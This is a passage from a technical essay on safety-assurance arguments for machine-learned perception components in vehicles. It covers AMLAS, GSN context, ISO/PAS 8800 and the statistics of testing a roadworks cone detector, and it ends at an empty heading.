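The first two stages separate what the vehicle needs from how the model is measured, which machine learning teams often confuse. A stage 1 requirement describes the vehicle's need and would apply equally to a detector built without machine learning. In stage 2, the team translates that requirement into measures that suit a trained model. Mean average precision, for example, combines in one score how many objects a detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit. The team has to justify the translation, because a model can reach the score without meeting the original requirement.

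In stage 3, the team sets requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of the data. The stop-sign team in the example has images from Germany for a car that will drive in Britain, so it has to remove the ones with irrelevant signs. Completeness takes more work. Six features, such as rain, glare and damage to the sign, have three or four levels each, which makes 1,728 combinations. The team is supposed to obtain samples of every combination that can occur.

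The verification data for stage 5 need not be balanced or complete. Paterson and colleagues want them to over-represent realistic cases that are likely to cause trouble, such as a partly covered sign in fog and poor light. This makes the test more demanding, but the success rate on such a set does not estimate the success rate on the road.

All six stages rest on the assumption that the engineers responsible for the whole system have given the component the right requirements. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses AMLAS for only one part of a larger case. Separate arguments cover the system around the model and the ethical trade-offs of using it.

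The clearest change from the 2021 version is in stage 6. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) followed that version for a pedestrian detector, and its stage 6 documents are a log of erroneous behaviour, a set of operational scenarios and integration test results. In the journal version, the team instead starts with a log of deployment assumptions, which covers hardware, software libraries and the inputs the model is likely to receive. The team then checks the actual platform against the log and writes a test plan before running the tests. The argument also includes a claim that the team will manage violations of these assumptions throughout the component's life.

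This is an improvement for a component whose surroundings change. But the journal version no longer includes the log of erroneous behaviour as a separate stage 6 document, and other engineers could use that log to see which mistakes to expect. A team that follows the journal version would benefit from still keeping one, as Burton and Herd's G2.3 in effect requires.

### Where a labelling error would show up

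Suppose labellers skip cones that barely stand out against a dark barrier, in both the training and the test images. This would make G3.2 false in Burton and Herd's layout and violate the accuracy requirement in stage 3 of AMLAS. Paterson and colleagues illustrate that requirement with a rule that the box drawn around a stop sign must contain the entire sign, even if something covers part of it. The team in their example trains its labellers and checks a random sample of the boxes.

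The error would not show up in the performance figures of either layout. The network learns to ignore such cones, and the test labels then count missing them as correct. The measured success rate may even rise, since the hardest cones are no longer counted. Burton and Herd add that labelling errors can fall disproportionately on particular kinds of input, so a low overall error rate is not sufficient evidence. Images from a simulator avoid most of the labelling problem but make G3.1 harder to support.

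Stage 5 of AMLAS gives the team another chance to find the error, because the team must argue separately that the verification data are sufficient to test what the requirement was meant to achieve. An independent team that labels its own images may notice the faint cones, but it will probably repeat the mistake if it hires the same labelling firm or uses the same instructions.

The layout by causes is more convenient for a reviewer, who can take a known failure and look for the claim that deals with it. The layout by stages is more useful to a team deciding what to produce next and who should produce it. Paterson and colleagues criticise several earlier argument structures, including Burton and Herd's, for not explaining how to connect the argument to the development process. This criticism is largely fair, although Burton and Herd do outline a cycle of training, evaluation and safety analysis.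 They also built their structure partly from the 2021 version of AMLAS. A project could use the stages to organise its work and the causes to check whether anything is missing.

### What published cases have established

Borg and colleagues wrote a safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When SMIRK's radar reports an object less than four seconds from collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A monitor then rejects images that differ too much from the training data, to keep the car from braking for other objects. The safety case became large even though the team deliberately chose an easy operating domain: a rural single-lane road on a clear day, a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian.

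The evidence is strong for pedestrians in full view. The team used images of children only for verification, not for training, and the complete component still found 99.4% of the children within 80 m. The largest position error on the verification data was 12.8 cm, against a limit of 50 cm. In the simulated drives, the car never braked for a cone or any other simple shape placed in its path.

The component needed the monitor to meet one requirement, which allowed at most 0.1% false detections per image within 80 m. The network alone produced 0.21%, and the monitor reduced this to 0.015%. But the monitor also rejected real pedestrians, which raised misses within 80 m from 210 to 2,972. In the subgroup results, all 2,762 additional misses occurred within 50 m, and 2,546 of them involved men. The component still met its limit on misses, so a single overall limit can hide poor performance on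 particular subgroups.

Another requirement was that in 99% of five-image sequences, the component should miss a pedestrian at most once. The table of test results applies a looser limit, allowing two or more misses in 3% of sequences. With the monitor switched on, 2.3% of sequences had two or more misses, so the component passed the test but did not meet the requirement as written. A diagram that joins the requirement to the test results with an arrow would not show this discrepancy.

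The requirement for the whole system had a different weakness. Under it, the car had to start emergency braking when a collision with a pedestrian was imminent, but did not have to avoid the collision. The car started braking in all 25 pedestrian scenarios but still hit the pedestrian in two of them, once at 15.99 m/s after approaching at 16 m/s. Both count as successful tests.

Several claims remained unresolved. On the verification data, the complete component found only 78% of partly hidden pedestrians. The simulator contained only the objects the team had added, so the tests covered very few of the things that a car might mistake for a person. The team also gave all pedestrians the same radar signature. Results on an earlier test set also bear on the stop-sign example. For partly hidden pedestrians, the network's average precision was 0.92, above the 0.90 required in that example, but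 it found only 78% of them, far below the 95% that the vehicle was supposed to need.

Festor and colleagues applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. According to Paterson and colleagues, scoping and requirements were a significant challenge because intensive care treatment is complex and uncertain. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe and how the model could contribute to them.

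A second medical safety case, for a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer, changed after deployment. The system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard missing from the original analysis. The team had to revisit the hazard analysis behind stage 1. A cone detector could fail in a similar way if it found a row of cones but marked the end of the row too early.

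Burton and Herd cite *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions* (2021) as a convincing safety case for a simple function. The case is convincing partly because Burton and colleagues used learning vector quantization, which classifies an input by comparing it with a small set of learned examples. An image detector has millions of parameters and an open-ended variety of inputs, so its developers cannot simply copy the argument.

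### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, is the car industry's specification for learned components. When the specification was still in preparation, *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) described its scope as including the evidence needed to support an assurance argument for the safety of the whole system. Paterson and colleagues list ISO/PAS 8800 among the guidance that AMLAS has supported.

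According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), work under the specification begins with constructing the assurance argument and defining the AI system's safety requirements, before data management and model development. The team therefore has to decide what it will need to show before it has results, which makes it harder to build the argument around whatever evidence is available. The sources for the safety requirements include the vehicle's safety requirements, the definition of the inputs, safety analyses and weaknesses found in operation. Much of this corresponds to Burton and Herd's G2.

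The specification supplements the older standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies it together with ISO 26262, the standard for hazards caused by faults, to a model that estimates a battery's charge. These two are enough because the system has no complex sensors. A camera-based cone detector would also need ISO 21448, which covers hazards that occur without a fault.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers are supposed to receive performance targets already derived from the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), no such targets exist for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but the driver must take over on request. This matters for the contract because, if the paper is right, a team could follow the specification carefully and still have no good reason for a limit of 5% rather than 2% or 10%.

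### The cone detector's argument in outline

Herd and Heinemann base their argument for their cone detector on the claim that the team has reduced weaknesses in the model and the data. The outline below places their test result in Burton and Herd's wider structure. It uses the illustrative contract from above, and the other support is what a developer might plausibly provide.

| Claim | Content for the cone detector | Support |
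|---|---|---|
| G1 | Under assumptions *A*, the detector meets guarantees *G* within the allowed failure rates | G2 to G6, through a strategy of arguing over the causes of failure |
| G2 | Meeting these requirements keeps the detector's contribution to the vehicle's risk acceptably low | Hazard analysis, braking calculations and a list of known weaknesses |
| G3 | The images represent the roadworks in *A*, and their labels are accurate | Analysis of the conditions covered and a second check of the labels |
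| G4 | The design reduces errors and limits their effects | Comparison of models, tests of the tracker and a map that also lists roadworks |
| G5 | On the test data, the detector misses at most 5% of cones | Test report: 2,334 cones found and 106 missed |
| G6 | The manufacturer will detect new causes of failure and respond to them | Monitoring plan and a procedure for restricting the function |

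Three assurance claim points on this outline, one for each kind of assertion, will serve as examples from here on.

**ACP-C** is on the hollow arrow from G1 to the description of the operating domain. It marks the developer's assertion that the description is accurate and fits the roadworks where drivers will use the function. A new type of cone on the road could make this assertion false.

**ACP-S** is on the solid arrow from G5 to the test report. The detector missed 4.3% of the cones, which is within the limit before allowing for sampling error. But the contract would require separate counts for cones within 100 m and more distant ones, and the published count combines them. Herd and Heinemann treat the result as less certain than the number of cones suggests because knowledge of the dataset's quality is limited.

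At **ACP-I**, on the solid arrow from G1 to the strategy, the developer asserts that G2 to G6, if true, are enough to establish G1. G5 covers 2,440 cones in a test set. To extend that claim to every cone the car will meet under the stated conditions, as G1 requires, the developer relies on G3 and on the team having found every cause of failure that matters.

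## Supporting the context

At G1, the developer of the cone detector relies on more than the description of the operating domain associated with ACP-C. The safety requirements come from the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, another team mounts the camera that supplies the images, and labellers, testers and road crews must all mean the same thing by "cone". In Burton and Herd's layout, a flaw in the context of G1 weakens every claim under G2. How confident the developer can be depends largely on evidence from the vehicle's designers.

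Hawkins and colleagues want reasons to think that each piece of context is both appropriate and trustworthy. For the cone detector, a developer might offer these reasons.

| Context | Support for its being appropriate | Support for its being trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | A comparison with roadworks in every country where the car is on sale | Photographs of sites that confirm the description, and a record of revisions |
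| Requirements from the vehicle | Calculations for this car's brakes, speed and planner | An independent review of the calculations |
| Quality of the images | Test images from the same type of camera at the same height | Calibration records and a self-test for dirt |
| Hazard list | An analysis of this function on motorways, including harm to road workers | A recognised method, a qualified team and a check against accident reports |
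| Definition of a cone | A comparison with everything that crews use to close a lane | Close agreement between people who apply the definition separately |

Much of the support for the requirements lies outside the detector's safety case. In the 2021 AMLAS guidance, Hawkins and colleagues leave the argument that these requirements are right to the safety case of the whole system, which works only if someone writes that argument. *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), a white paper from the motor industry body MISRA, says that no single organisation is responsible for assuring that all the different aspects work together to avoid harm. A car maker might therefore assume that road authorities use standard cones, while the authorities don't know about this assumption.

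The developer can still check the step from the vehicle's requirements to those on the model. The AMLAS guidance mentions two common ways to do this, expert review and simulation of a system that meets the model's requirements. For the cone detector, engineers could replace the network with a program that misses exactly 5% of the cones and check whether the simulated car stays out of the closed lane. If the car enters the lane, the requirement is wrong, however good the real network is.

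Context can also stop being appropriate while every document remains accurate. AMLAS gives the example of models that predict deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care. These models are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which vary with demand and capacity. When beds are short, a hospital may admit only sicker patients, so "intensive care patients" then refers to a different group. The context description should therefore include the admission criteria.

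### What a context box asserts

A developer could put any of these five things in a context box, but specialists disagree about what doing so would mean. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role in Assurance Argument*, discusses a goal from the first version of the GSN standard, that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. The context box beside this goal reads "Control System Definition", and Graydon compares three interpretations of the box.

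The author may be claiming that the system in operation matches the definition. That claim could be false, so a reviewer has to check it. The author may instead only be identifying the system that the goal is about, which is neither true nor false. The box might also just point to a document where readers can find details. Its effect on the argument is then unclear, because different readers could look up different things.

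The standard forbids using context for information that supports a claim, which rules out the first reading. Yet Hawkins and colleagues, including Graydon, had treated context as something that can be true and needs an argument. In their insulin pump example, the list of hazards has to be complete, but the safety argument does not include its completeness as a goal. Graydon concludes that the two accounts contradict each other. He finds that citing a document as context in the 2011 scheme amounts to claiming both that the document is the kind of thing its name suggests and that it has every property the argument below it requires.

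He illustrates the danger with two people who review a large argument in parts. Reviewer A thinks a context box citing a hazard list only explains the term "hazard list", so A sees nothing to check. Reviewer B, who examines the claims further down, takes the box as a claim that the list is complete and assumes that A has checked this. Neither checks it, so the system could enter service with a significant hazard missing from the list.

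Graydon proposes that context should only define terms. Each context box would have the form "X : Y", and readers would judge the argument as if Y stood wherever X appears. An author could not give two definitions of a term that apply to the same element, or define a term in terms of itself. In his revision of the insulin pump argument, one box defines "identified credible hazards" as the hazards in the hazard log. He adds the claim that the log contains all credible hazards as a new goal, which needs evidence like any other. Rushby later took a similar view of context.

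I think the proposal is an improvement, but a definition can avoid a difficulty by excluding it. Graydon's revised argument defines "insulin pump" as the device shipped to wholesalers. The argument therefore does not cover a pump that a patient has altered at home, although the patient still depends on that pump. Reviewers need to ask what each definition excludes and who deals with the excluded cases.

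The same question arises for the cone detector, because Herd and Heinemann put its safety requirement in a context node. If the node is a definition, it defines what "safe" means for this component. The argument still needs a claim, supported by evidence, that a detector meeting the requirement will keep the car out of the closed lane. That claim belongs at G2 in the outline of the cone detector's argument.

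The dispute has practical consequences when software processes safety cases. *OntoGSN* (Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) turns Version 3 of the GSN standard into rules that a computer can apply. Under one rule, if an assumption is untrue, any element that has it as context is also untrue. The rule does not cover context elements, because they belong to a different class, references to artefacts. But documentation from fortiss, the research institute behind the software, allows a context element to contain a statement. If a developer wrote "all roadworks use standard cones" in a context element instead of an assumption, this rule would give no warning when the statement became false.

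OMG's standard for exchanging assurance cases has the same ambiguity. Authors can use the AssertedContext relationship both for material that helps readers interpret a claim and for a claim that must hold as a precondition. A chapter proposed for the *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, v2.4* adopts Graydon's definition almost unchanged, but it allows an author to cite a document instead of defining a phrase. Readers would then know which phrase the document explains, but not necessarily which part of the document explains it.

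### How complete the description of the inputs is

Moving a claim of completeness into its own goal makes it visible, but the developer still has to support it. Burton and Herd propose three kinds of evidence for the claim that the input space is well enough defined (G2.1): standard definitions for describing scenes, a set of known triggering conditions, and observations from the real environment. The definitions are qualitative, so they may omit important features without anyone knowing. Burton and Herd want the other two kinds of evidence to confirm that the definitions fit the real environment.

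A reasonable list of operating conditions can easily miss one. An example in the AMLAS guidance requires images for an autonomous vehicle from all times of day and under sunlight, cloud, headlights on rural roads and urban street lighting. It omits the floodlights often used at motorway construction sites at night, which can dazzle a camera and cast hard shadows behind the cones.

A survey can give a rough idea of how much is still missing. Suppose a team visits 400 randomly chosen construction sites and writes down every feature that might affect the camera. Suppose also that 12 of these features each occur at only one site. By a standard statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, the expected number of new features at the next site is about

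12 / 400 = 0.03

or one new feature in every 33 sites or so. These figures are invented, and the method assumes that the next site comes from the same population as the 400. It also can't count a feature that the team looks at without noticing.

The completeness of this description also matters for out-of-distribution detectors, because defining unfamiliar inputs requires defining familiar ones. In Burton and Herd's table for the pedestrian network, the context row for such a detector therefore refers back to G2.1 for both the severity of the uncertainty and the possible improvements. It adds only that people cannot readily interpret the network.

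"In distribution" could mean either close to the training images by some numerical measure or within the operating domain that the safety case describes. An image of wet cones at dusk might be within the domain but unlike anything in the training data, so a monitor that compares inputs with the training images would reject it. The same monitor would accept an image of cones on a racetrack if similar images were in the training data, even if racetracks were outside the domain. The monitor in the SMIRK safety case rejected thousands of real pedestrians, which the system was supposed to detect.

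The developer therefore has to say which inputs the monitor should reject before using it to make up for a poor description of the inputs. Burton and Herd also point out that the decision to use a monitor assumes that unfamiliar inputs will occur in operation and that they will measurably affect whether the component meets its safety requirements. Good results from testing the monitor are a matter of evidence and would not establish either assumption.

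### Narrowing the domain or relaxing the task

Two of Burton and Herd's improvements for G2.1, restricting the environment and detecting all obstacles, reduce how much the developer must describe. If the pedestrian-detection network is used only on a fenced factory site where everyone wears a yellow vest, the team can list the relevant conditions much more completely than for a city street.

Restricting the domain means that people can use the function less often. The car also has to recognise when it is about to leave the domain. That is easy for a speed limit but hard for fog, which the camera may judge badly for the same reason that it misses cones. Drivers may also lose track of when the function is available, and rely on it when it is switched off.

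Burton and Herd allow the developer to loosen restrictions once experience in operation has raised confidence, but the developer must then repeat the assurance process for the wider domain. Burton and Herd also suggest testing with inputs outside the assumptions to find out whether the assumptions are well chosen. If a cone detector approved for visibility down to 200 m fails at 190 m, the limit leaves almost no room for error in measuring visibility.

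If the network only has to detect obstacles, human or not, the team no longer needs to define what a pedestrian looks like. A person in a wheelchair, a person carrying a ladder and a child in a costume are all obstacles. The team can define an obstacle largely in physical terms, for example as anything taller than 20 cm in the car's path, and other sensors can help to detect it.

But the planner then has less information about what is ahead. A pedestrian at the kerb may step into the road, whereas a litter bin will not. A car that cannot distinguish them has to slow down for both or risk hitting a pedestrian. Slowing down for every bin would irritate passengers, and unexpected braking can cause a rear-end collision.

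The loss would be greater for cones, which matter mainly as markers. The gap between two cones contains no obstacle, so a car that only avoids obstacles could drive through it into the closed lane. The developer could relax the requirement only partly, so that the network must detect any row of similar objects across or along a lane. This would include the flat plates that some crews use instead of cones, but probably also the marker posts beside many ordinary roads, so false alarms would become more common.

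### The cone detector's operating domain

Herd and Heinemann do not specify an operating domain for their detector. The table below lists testable versions of conditions from the illustrative contract, again with invented figures.

| Condition in the contract | Testable version | How to find out whether it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway roadworks | The map shows a motorway and no tunnel | The car checks its position on the map |
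| Daylight or dusk | The sun is at most 6° below the horizon | The car calculates this from time and position |
| No snow or dense fog | Visibility is at least 200 m and there is no snow on the road | The car estimates this from images and weather reports |
| Standard cones | All cones are red or orange with white bands and 50 to 100 cm tall | People inspect construction sites |
| Speed | The car drives at 90 km/h or less | The car measures its speed |
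| Clean and calibrated camera | Dirt covers less than 2% of the view, and the camera points within 0.2° of its intended direction | The camera runs a self-test |

Some of the limits follow from what the vehicle needs. For example, if the camera's direction is off by 0.2°, a cone 100 m away appears about 35 cm to one side of its true position. The vehicle's engineers have to decide whether the planner can tolerate that error.

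If we follow Graydon, the table only defines "operating domain". At ACP-C, we then need to support the claim that these conditions hold whenever the function is active. The car can enforce the limits on speed and daylight by switching the function off, but it cannot control which cones a crew puts on the road.

The first deficit therefore concerns local cone designs. The developer may have written the description from one country's regulations, while crews elsewhere use taller, yellow or unbanded cones. *Simulating an Autonomous System in CARLA using ROS 2* (2025) describes another cone detector built on YOLOv8, in which most of the camera model's classification errors were between cone types that look alike. Such errors would do little harm here, since the function only needs to know that an object is a cone. But that system also checks whether clusters of sensor data match the expected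 size of a cone, and a check like this could discard a real cone of an unusual height.

To treat the deficit, the developer could restrict the function to countries where a survey has confirmed the description. If a random sample of 300 sites in a country contained no unusual cones, the developer could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of sites there have them, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049. Even a rate below 1% could be a problem, because a crew with unusual cones probably uses them for the whole site. The detector might then miss every cone in the row, leaving the planner no neighbouring cones to rely on. The developer should also test the detector with the designs used in other countries, and have the car slow down wherever a map lists roadworks. Crews could buy cones of a new design after the survey, so somebody has to keep watching for them.

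The second deficit is night work. The contract excludes the night, but crews often work then to avoid heavy traffic, and drivers will expect the function to work at night too. The testable condition uses the position of the sun because a light sensor could mistake a floodlit site for dusk. Night may fall while the car is inside a site. At 90 km/h, a car takes nearly 7 minutes to pass through 10 km of roadworks, and in Germany the sun can sink by about 1° in that time. The function should therefore not start at such a site once the sun is more than 5° below the horizon. A traffic jam could keep the car in the site for longer, so the car must also be able to warn the driver and hand over control there.

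This treatment makes the description fit the actual use of the function, but it makes the function much less useful. If 70% of the cones on a road appear at night, as in the earlier hypothetical example, the driver gets no help with most of them. The alternative is to extend the domain to the night and collect the evidence for it. Herd and Heinemann's simulations included a short night segment, but it produced too little data to remove some uncertainty about the detector's performance. A developer who wanted to include night work would need much more night data, including images of floodlit sites.

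## Supporting the evidence

ACP-S marks the step from the cone detector's test report to claim G5, that the detector misses at most 5% of the cones in the test data. Supporting the claim as worded requires only correct labels and a count. The developer also wants to predict how the detector will do on further images from the same source, and that prediction also depends on chance and how the team collected the images. ACP-I addresses whether that source resembles real roadworks.

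A test report is only one kind of evidence that a developer can cite for a learned component.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Usual deficit |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | The success rate on images from the same source | Related images and wrong labels |
| Tests by condition | Conditions in which the component does worse | Very few examples of rare conditions |
| Simulation | The effect of one change in an otherwise identical scene | Rendered images may affect the network differently from camera images |
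| Robustness checks | How sensitive the output is to chosen disturbances | Other disturbances may matter more |
| Formal verification | That no disturbance within a defined region changes the result | The regions are tiny, and large networks take too much computing |
| Data-set audit | How many labels are wrong and which listed conditions are missing | Auditors may share the labellers' blind spots |
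| Test of an out-of-distribution detector | The share of chosen unfamiliar inputs that it rejects | The chosen inputs may be easier than those on the road |

### What the cone test establishes

The team keeps some images out of training for a held-out test, because a network can do well on its training images just by fitting their details. The team should set aside whole construction sites rather than single frames. If it assigns frames at random, nearly identical frames from one drive end up in both sets, and the network is in effect tested on images it was trained on.

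Herd and Heinemann report the result of their test as recall, the share of actual cones that the detector found:

2,334 / (2,334 + 106) = 0.9566

The detector's true recall *p* is the share it would find in an unlimited supply of such cones. To judge *p* from the test, we can start by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This is a uniform prior, which Herd and Heinemann also use unless they know something about the domain that justifies another. Each value of *p* then gains or loses weight depending on how well it predicts the result. If the detector finds or misses each cone independently, the weight is proportional to

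*p*²³³⁴ × (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁶

Scaling this curve so that the area under it equals 1 gives a Beta distribution with parameters 2,335 and 107. The area to the right of any threshold is the probability that true recall is at least that high. With illustrative thresholds, this probability is about 0.93 for 95%, 0.18 for 96% and under 0.001 for 97%.

The same report is fairly good evidence that the component meets a 95% requirement and strong evidence that it doesn't meet a 97% one. More test images would probably narrow the curve around 95.7%, which would strengthen the case for meeting the 95% requirement but not the 97% one.

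### Cones in the same drive

The calculation treats the 2,440 cones as independent trials. Frames from one drive are not independent, though, because hidden cones tend to stay hidden and all the frames share the same light and camera.

Suppose, for illustration, that each cone appears in ten frames and that the results in any two of them have a correlation of 0.5. By a standard formula for clustered samples, the ten results are then worth

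10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8

independent ones. The whole test is worth about 444 cones instead of 2,440. Measured recall is still 95.66%, but the probability that true recall is at least 95% drops from 0.93 to about 0.70.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims, and it offers a more cautious calculation that allows for correlation. A simpler precaution is to recalculate recall many times, each time drawing whole sites at random from the test set, and see how much it varies. The team can do this only if the test report records which site each frame came from, so a reviewer at ACP-S should ask for that.

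### How far recall supports a safety claim

Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, examined how much of a good recall figure remains after allowing for other weaknesses. Their example was a motorway function that hands control back to the driver at construction signs, using a network they trained on a public dataset of German traffic signs. The network recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98%.

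They then looked at why this figure might be too optimistic. With 480 signs, chance alone gives a 95% interval from 95.6% to 99.1%. Allowing for calibration, how well the network's confidence scores match its actual success, widened the interval to between 94% and 99.4%. Finally, they considered how many of the specified conditions the test data cover, using assumed values instead of measuring the coverage. The lower end of the interval fell to 91% with 99% coverage and to 70% with 90% coverage. They conclude that one should use a value of at most 94% for safety purposes.

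That is a reasonable limit on what a cautious developer should claim, but it doesn't estimate how well the network performs, since the upper end of the interval stayed near 100%. The allowance for calibration is also debatable. Recall depends only on which signs the network got right, so two networks that make the same decisions have the same recall even if one has far worse confidence scores. Herd and Burton argue that poor calibration can cause misclassifications, but any that occurred in the test are already counted among the ten misses.

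The allowance for coverage has a better basis, because a test cannot reveal misses in conditions it doesn't include. But the size of the allowance comes from the formula Herd and Burton chose, not from any observed link between coverage and recall. They themselves want empirical studies of how well their intervals capture the real statistical uncertainty.

Even a precise recall figure may measure the wrong thing. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) observe that it is often unclear how metrics for learned functions relate to safety requirements and how to choose target values. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) reviews work on cars and finds limited explanation of how metrics and their values follow from safety objectives.

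Recall for the cone detector also counts every miss equally, although some misses matter far more than others. The team could run the tracker and the planner on the same recordings and count how often the car fails to recognise the closed lane in time. This count would measure the hazard more directly, but each site would provide only one result instead of dozens.

### Labels that share the detector's mistakes

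A sound calculation does not help if the counts are wrong. Take the faint cones in front of a dark barrier again, and suppose that the labellers and the detector both missed 25 of them. They appear in neither the 2,334 nor the 106. Adding them gives a recall of

2,334 / (2,440 + 25) = 0.9469

or 94.69%. The probability that true recall is at least 95% falls from 0.93 to about 0.22. The 25 cones are invented, but they make up only 1% of the total, and 17 would be enough to bring the measured value below 95%.

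Other labelling mistakes make the detector look worse than it is. If a labeller draws a box around an orange bucket and the detector rightly ignores it, the test counts a miss. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the overall rate of label errors how far the measured recall is off, or even in which direction.

Many audits would not find the cones that both the labellers and the detector overlooked. If auditors check a sample of the boxes, they see only objects that are already labelled. Comparing the labels with the detector's output finds only disagreements, and neither includes these cones. To find them, somebody has to look at whole images without seeing the existing boxes.

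The chance of finding the cones also depends on the size of the sample and how the cones are spread across images. If a second team relabels a randomly chosen tenth of the images and each of the 25 cones is in a different image, the chance of finding none of them is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. If all 25 are in three images of the same site, the chance is 0.9³, or about 73%. The auditors should therefore choose some images from every site, and more from scenes where cones are hard to see.

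Burton and Herd add that errors can enter after labelling, when software rescales images or converts data from several sources to one format. A box in the right place on the original image may end up beside the cone on the smaller copy. Many people have looked for mistakes in widely used public datasets, but the developer still has to argue that the labels are sound and that the images suit the intended use.

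An audit can also check which conditions the images cover. Herd and Burton give an example with seven features of a scene, such as time of day, rain, road condition and reflections. The values of these features form 960 combinations. Covering them all takes a lot of data, so test engineers often settle for every *pair* of values, of which there are only 167. A few dozen well-chosen images could contain all the pairs, and the audit would report complete coverage. The dataset might still have no image of a wet road at night with reflections, even though it had images of wet roads at night, reflections at night and reflections on wet roads.

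### Breaking the result down by condition

An overall figure can hide poor performance on a subgroup, as SMIRK's results showed. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a recent object detector, YOLOv12, on 10,000 images from a large public collection of American driving scenes. They grouped the results for each type of object by weather and time of day. The results for people follow.

| Condition | Found | Missed | Recall |
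|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 22.7% |

The overall figure is almost the same as the clear-day figure, so it doesn't show that the detector missed 17 of 22 people in fog. With a uniform prior, the 95% interval for recall in fog runs from about 10% to 44%. If the 22 results are independent, they already show a serious weakness, though Herd and colleagues present this as a case where the team needs more data. A detector with a true recall of 65% would find five or fewer of 22 people less than once in 10,000 tries. The main doubt is whether the results are independent, since the 22 people could be a few groups standing at the same crossing.

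With so few results, the estimate also depends on the choice of prior and the accuracy of the weather labels. When Herd and colleagues replaced a pessimistic prior with an optimistic one, the estimate for clear days moved by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while the estimate for fog moved by almost seven points. They also moved some clear-day results into the fog group to imitate wrong weather labels, and even small amounts visibly raised the estimate for fog. The weather labels therefore need an audit, as the boxes do.

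Testing more in each condition would help, but the number of conditions grows quickly. The stop-sign example in AMLAS has 1,728 combinations of features. Spread evenly, the 2,440 cones would provide 1.4 for each. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses at most 5% of cones in one combination, the team needs at least 59 independent cones with no misses, or about 102,000 for all combinations. A team therefore has to merge conditions, which may hide one where the detector performs poorly. Herd and colleagues give the example of people in dark clothing at night, whom the detector might miss more often than others in the same group.

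A team that adds difficult images on purpose, as AMLAS recommends, needs to count them separately. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes testing to find failures from testing to assess reliability. If the cone team added 200 deliberately hard cones to its test set and the detector missed 60 of them, recall would fall to 93.7%, although the detector had not changed.

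### What a simulator adds

In a simulator, the team can change only one thing. It can render the same 500 cones on a dry road and on a wet one. If the detector misses 30 cones on the wet road that it found on the dry one, and finds 5 that it had missed, the simulated water caused the difference, because nothing else changed. On a real road, the traffic, the light and the position of the car would also have changed. The detector can also fail in a simulator without hurting anyone.

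The result applies to simulated images of water, which may differ from real ones. A network may rely on details of real images that the simulator leaves out, or react to artefacts that no camera produces. Burton and Herd point out that such differences can also leave triggering conditions undiscovered during development.

The developer can check whether simulator results carry over to real construction sites by rebuilding some of those sites in the simulator and running the detector on both versions. Comparing only the totals isn't enough, because the detector could find 190 of 200 cones in both the photographs and the rendered images but miss a different ten in each. The simulator helps predict which cones cause trouble only if the detector misses the same ones in both.

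### Tests without a single failure

Missed cones are common, so a few thousand cones are enough to estimate the miss rate. The failures that matter most are much rarer, and the best test result is usually that none occurred.

Let *q* be the probability of a failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate we cannot rule out is the one that would still give a clean test 5% of the time:

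(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, and therefore

*q* ≈ 3/*n*

A similar calculation with one failure in the test gives about 4.7/*n*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

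Suppose the vehicle's engineers can tolerate the detector missing a whole row of cones at one construction site in 10,000. To support that rate, the developer would need to test 30,000 different sites without such a failure, which would take a test car visiting ten sites a day more than eight years. Herd and colleagues likewise consider it impractical to demonstrate a low rate of catastrophic events just by driving enough miles.

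Counting frames instead of sites does not shorten the test. If 30,000 frames come from 30 sites, and the detector either sees the row throughout a site or never does, there are only 30 trials. The bound is then about 10%, rather than the 0.01% that 30,000 independent trials would give. If the detector fails once and the team trains a new version, the earlier clean trials tested a different network, so the team can count them in full only if it can argue that the change did no harm elsewhere.

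The developer can reduce the burden by not relying on the detector alone. If a digital map omits at most 1 in 100 sites and the detector misses the row at no more than 1 in 100, both fail at no more than 1 in 10,000 sites, provided the failures are independent. Each claim needs only 300 clean trials. The developer then has to defend the assumption of independence, which could easily be false. A crew that sets up an emergency site overnight may not have told the map provider, and may have used whatever cones it had available.

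### Small disturbances and formal proof

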